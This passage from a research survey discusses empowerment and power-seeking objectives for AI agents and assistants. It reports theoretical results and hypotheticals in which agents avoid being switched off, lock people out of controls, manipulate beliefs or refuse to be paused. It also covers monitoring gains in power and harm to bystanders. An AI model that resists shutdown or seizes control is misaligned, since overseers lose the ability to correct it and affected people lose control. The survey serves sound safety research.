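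An agent can become more useful when people give it more specific advice about what they want. Advice from a language model sharply raised the success rates of Pappalardo and colleagues' agents on some targets, but someone first had to name the target. The human labels in *COLLIE* can express a dislike of hazards as well as a preference for certain goals.

### Does seeking control mean seeking power?

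An agent that keeps its options open may resist people who want to limit them. In a 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied when an agent with an ordinary reward would do this. They defined a state's power as the reward an agent could expect to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

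$V_R^*(s)$ is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from $s$ under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change.

Suppose an agent can go left to a room with one exit or right to a room with three. Each exit leads to a different final state, where the agent stays forever. If the rewards of the four final states are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the left room has a power of 0.5 and the right room has a power of 0.75, the average value of the highest of three rewards. Going right is the better choice for a sufficiently patient agent in three quarters of cases, because the best final state is equally likely to be any of the four. One-step empowerment is 0 bits in the left room and 1.58 bits in the right room, so both measures are higher in the right room.

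Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for worlds where the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. For any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If being switched off is a single final state and staying on can lead to many, most of these arrangements give a patient agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

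The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it can fully observe. It also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately and could reward an agent for being switched off. Turner has since argued that results about optimal policies are poor evidence about what trained systems will do. A 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drops the assumption of optimality and covers any decision procedure that is easy enough to redirect towards different outcomes. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly chosen desires and found a bias towards choices that leave more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. He concludes that this gives at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe.

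These objections matter less for an agent that maximises its own empowerment, because it is rewarded for control directly. Catenacci Volpi and Polani note that such an agent tends to preserve itself, since death or a complete breakdown leaves it with zero empowerment. Being switched off has the same effect. People's freedom to act can also reduce its reward. If a person keeps turning the dial to random positions after the agent has set it, the agent can raise its empowerment by locking the person out.

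How far the agent would go depends on its abilities, its horizon and what it senses. The pendulum controllers had no way to affect anyone, and an agent that looks three steps ahead may not foresee being switched off. The objective would be less safe in an agent without these limits.

Learning progress puts less direct pressure on an agent to seek control than empowerment does, because the agent earns nothing from control it has already mastered. But the agent may still have an incentive to stay on, since it can't make progress while it is off, and to acquire more equipment, which could give it more to learn. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish how strong these incentives are, because it covers rewards that depend on the current state, while learning progress depends on what the agent has already learned.

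Empowerment can also help people notice when an agent gains power. Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password before they could log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. The estimated empowerment of typing valid login details averaged 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The true average can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. A monitor could use such jumps to flag important actions without a list of them. It would still need information about which actions the agent was allowed to take, since logging in was part of the job in this test.

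## Maximising another person's empowerment

An assistant rewarded for another person's empowerment acts so that the person's actions have more influence on what happens next. For example, it has a reason to hand over control of a dial, whereas an agent rewarded for its own control has a reason to lock out anyone else who turns it. The assistant doesn't have to work out what the person wants, which is the difficult step in the usual approach, goal inference.

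### Whose actions count

Let $A^H_t$ be the person's action at step $t$, $S^+$ the state a random number of steps later, and $\pi_R$ the assistant's policy. The assistant's objective is

$$\max_{\pi_R}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(A^H_t;\, S^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

An agent measures its own empowerment by finding the action probabilities that maximise the information its actions carry about its future state. When an assistant maximises another person's empowerment, the information comes from the person's actions, and the assistant can affect it only by changing the person's situation. Suppose two blocks trap a person in the corner of a grid, and the person tries all four moves equally often. Every move leaves them in place, so their actions carry 0 bits about where they will be next. Removing one block raises this to 0.81 bits, and removing both raises it to 1.5 bits.

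This measure depends on what the person actually does, as does the effective empowerment that Song and colleagues measured in language-model agents. Someone who freely makes the same choice every time therefore scores zero.

### From doors to a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), added an estimate of the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

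$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s)$$

In one thought experiment, a robot operates four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place. A robot that guesses the person's goal may open the wrong door. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens one door to each of the two places they can reach, because opening the other two doors would not increase their empowerment further.

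In a grid test, an assistant could move four blocks that surrounded a simulated person. When the assistant tried to infer the person's goal, it succeeded every time if it had two candidate goals, including the true one. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence. When the assistant instead maximised the person's empowerment, it succeeded in all 100 trials but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for goal inference at its best.

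Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the site. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so the copilot's training bonus was the spread of final positions over ten random simulated continuations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The craft moved more slowly and steadily, which made it easier to steer. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

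The spread of positions is a crude substitute, and it worked badly in more complicated worlds. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with a contrastive estimate. One network, $\phi$, represents the state together with both agents' actions. Another, $\phi'$, leaves out the person's action, and a third, $\psi$, represents a later state. The assistant's reward is

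$$r = \big(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big)^{\top}\psi(s^+)$$

A person's empowerment is high when knowing their action makes the later state much easier to identify. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, the assistant moved ingredients for a simulated person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with this method, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random, 39 when it inferred the person's reward and 5 with the 2020 method. This method also scored highest in two other kitchens, by smaller margins.

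Myers and colleagues also proved the link between influence and reward that Song and colleagues cite. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the person's total effective empowerment and $J$ their average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$J \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the person favours better actions. Doubling the guaranteed reward takes four times the empowerment. The proof assumes a long horizon, a world where the person can reach every state, and possible rewards spread evenly over those states. Even then, it guarantees only a minimum. An assistant could raise the person's empowerment while their actual reward fell, as long as it stayed above that minimum.

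### A coding assistant that stops at choices

Programmers who use AI autocompletion often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part based on a wrong assumption. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a real choice. Their method, Empower, trains on only finished programs, without ratings or records of which suggestions people accepted.

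For each program, the method cuts the text at a random point $n$. A language model $\hat\pi$ then estimates the probability of the tokens $\ell$ that actually came next, and the method keeps the longest continuation that is still predictable enough:

$$i^* = \max\big\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1},\dots,\ell_{n+i} \mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_n) < \eta \,\big\}$$

Suppose a program breaks off after "for i in". The model gives "range" a probability of 0.97, the opening bracket 0.99, and the programmer's variable "n" 0.6. The running product is 0.97, then 0.96, then 0.58. A threshold of $\eta = 0.32$ requires a product above 0.80, so the training example ends after the bracket and leaves the loop's limit to the programmer. The researchers fine-tune the assistant on many such examples to teach it where to stop.

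The connection to empowerment comes from an upper bound on how much the programmer's next token tells about the later text $\ell^+$:

$$I(\ell_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\approx\; -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

A token that is easy to predict can't have much influence, so the programmer loses little by letting the assistant write it. The last step estimates an average from a single token, which Ellis and colleagues call a rough approximation.

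The bound counts unpredictable tokens as influence whether or not they matter. An arbitrary variable name is hard to guess and stays in the program, so it counts just as the choice of algorithm does. Belikov's notebook full of random letters raises the same problem. The model that estimates the probabilities also sees only the code, not the problem the code is meant to solve, so a step that the problem makes obvious can look like a free choice.

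Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with language models simulating the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion, then added up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives the share of 554 competitive programming problems for which the finished program passed every test. One alternative was to train the assistant on the next 20 tokens, regardless of where they ended. The last column gives the best result among all alternatives, including untrained assistants.

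| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Next 20 tokens | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but that figure matches only the fifth row. Across all six rows, the average improvement on 20-token training is about 107%. The researchers report no run in which the programmer worked alone, so Empower may have helped the programmer or only hindered them less than the other assistants did.

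The user study had 18 participants. Each spent 25 minutes alone on a Python problem, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
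| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance, but the preference for Empower is clearer. People may have liked an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less, regardless of where it stopped. The study used a threshold of 4, chosen after a pilot, which lets a continuation run until its probability falls to about 6%. That is far looser than the 80% used in the simulations, so the assistant people liked would have continued past many real choices. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants solved more problems with it.

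### When influence doesn't help a person reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals they could reach. For each goal $g$ on a list, $C(g)$ is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with later success counting for less. They combine these as

$$\text{Capability}(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(g)^{\zeta}$$

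Someone who can reach any of four goals for certain has 2 bits. The exponent $\zeta$ favours reliability. With $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham suggest, four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, the same as one certain goal. The assistant needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, but it doesn't need to know which goal this person has.

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected this measure to empowerment through what they call goal revelation: how much someone watching events could learn about which goal the person was pursuing. Write $G$ for the goal, $\xi$ for the series of states that follows, and $B$ for a minimum that rises with capability:

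$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A^H \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

The first inequality holds because when a person usually gets what they want, the result is good evidence of what they wanted. With two equally likely goals, each reached 90% of the time, an observer can name the goal correctly at least 90% of the time, so the result carries at least 0.53 bits of information about the goal. The second holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, and the third because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of acting. This minimum requires that no result satisfy two goals at once.

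High capability therefore guarantees some empowerment, but a person can have high empowerment and no capability. Suppose a person has four possible goals and three steps, and an assistant can switch on one of two control panels. The first has seven toggles that affect none of the goals. At each step the person can flip one toggle or do nothing, which makes $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second panel lets them reach any one of the goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment switches on the first panel, which leaves the person unable to reach any goal.

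Maximising goal revelation fails in another way. If someone rewires a panel so that each button does what a different button used to do, an observer who knows the wiring still learns just as much about the user's goal from the results. But a user who keeps pressing the same buttons never gets what they want.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random one-step worlds with 50 states each. In 58% of the worlds, the same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation. The design of these worlds made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and no controls were useless or miswired.

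For systems already in use, they calculate a lower bound on goal revelation from logs. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals, users reach the one they are pursuing in 90% of sessions, and an average session satisfies two of the eight. A goal picked at random would be satisfied 25% of the time, and the difference between the two rates implies at least 1.37 bits of goal revelation. They recommend using this figure only for monitoring, because training a system to raise it could make it meaningless.

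### Options people don't want

Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday, but they wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them. The copilot made a similar mistake when it hovered, because the goal of the game was to land. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, so that the assistant helps with a clear goal and keeps options open when it is unsure. Heitzig and Potham's measure would count the ability to have a child as part of the couple's power, but it could still give them a lower score once they had the child if they could then reach fewer other goals.

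Influence also differs from welfare, since people can use control badly and may prefer to leave some decisions to others. A supporter of empowerment can reply that pleasing people is an unreliable guide too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may favour behaviour that undermines people's long-term empowerment. The study uses "empowerment" in a broader sense than a quantity measured in bits, so it supports protecting people's control but does not show that any formula here measures the right thing.

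### Effects on bystanders

An assistant that helps one person may reduce another's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander had less control than with an assistant acting at random.

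| What the assistant could do | User's empowerment | User's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper counts any drop, however small, so an assistant with no real effect could score near 50% by chance. The gap in the last row is much stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander moved at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze them.

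It still caused harm in individual grids. In one, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would not have helped the user.

One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 other layouts where serving only the user had reduced the bystander's control. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected less.

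A simple sum would also let a large gain for one person outweigh a serious loss for another. Heitzig and Potham instead combine the capabilities of all the people $h$ like this:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi\,\text{Capability}_h(s)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a positive number that sets how much weight the weakest people get. With $\xi = 1$, a pair with 3 bits each scores 2, while a pair with 5 bits and 1 bit scores 0.91, although both pairs have 6 bits in total. If two people start out equal and one loses a whole bit, no gain to the other can make up for it.

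An assistant with such an objective may still act against people's wishes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs, redistributing power between them and sometimes refusing to be paused. The paper leaves open whether these are undesirable, because the assistant would do these things only when they increased total human power. But the assistant calculates that total from its own model of what people can do, and if that model is wrong, people may need to pause the assistant to correct the model.
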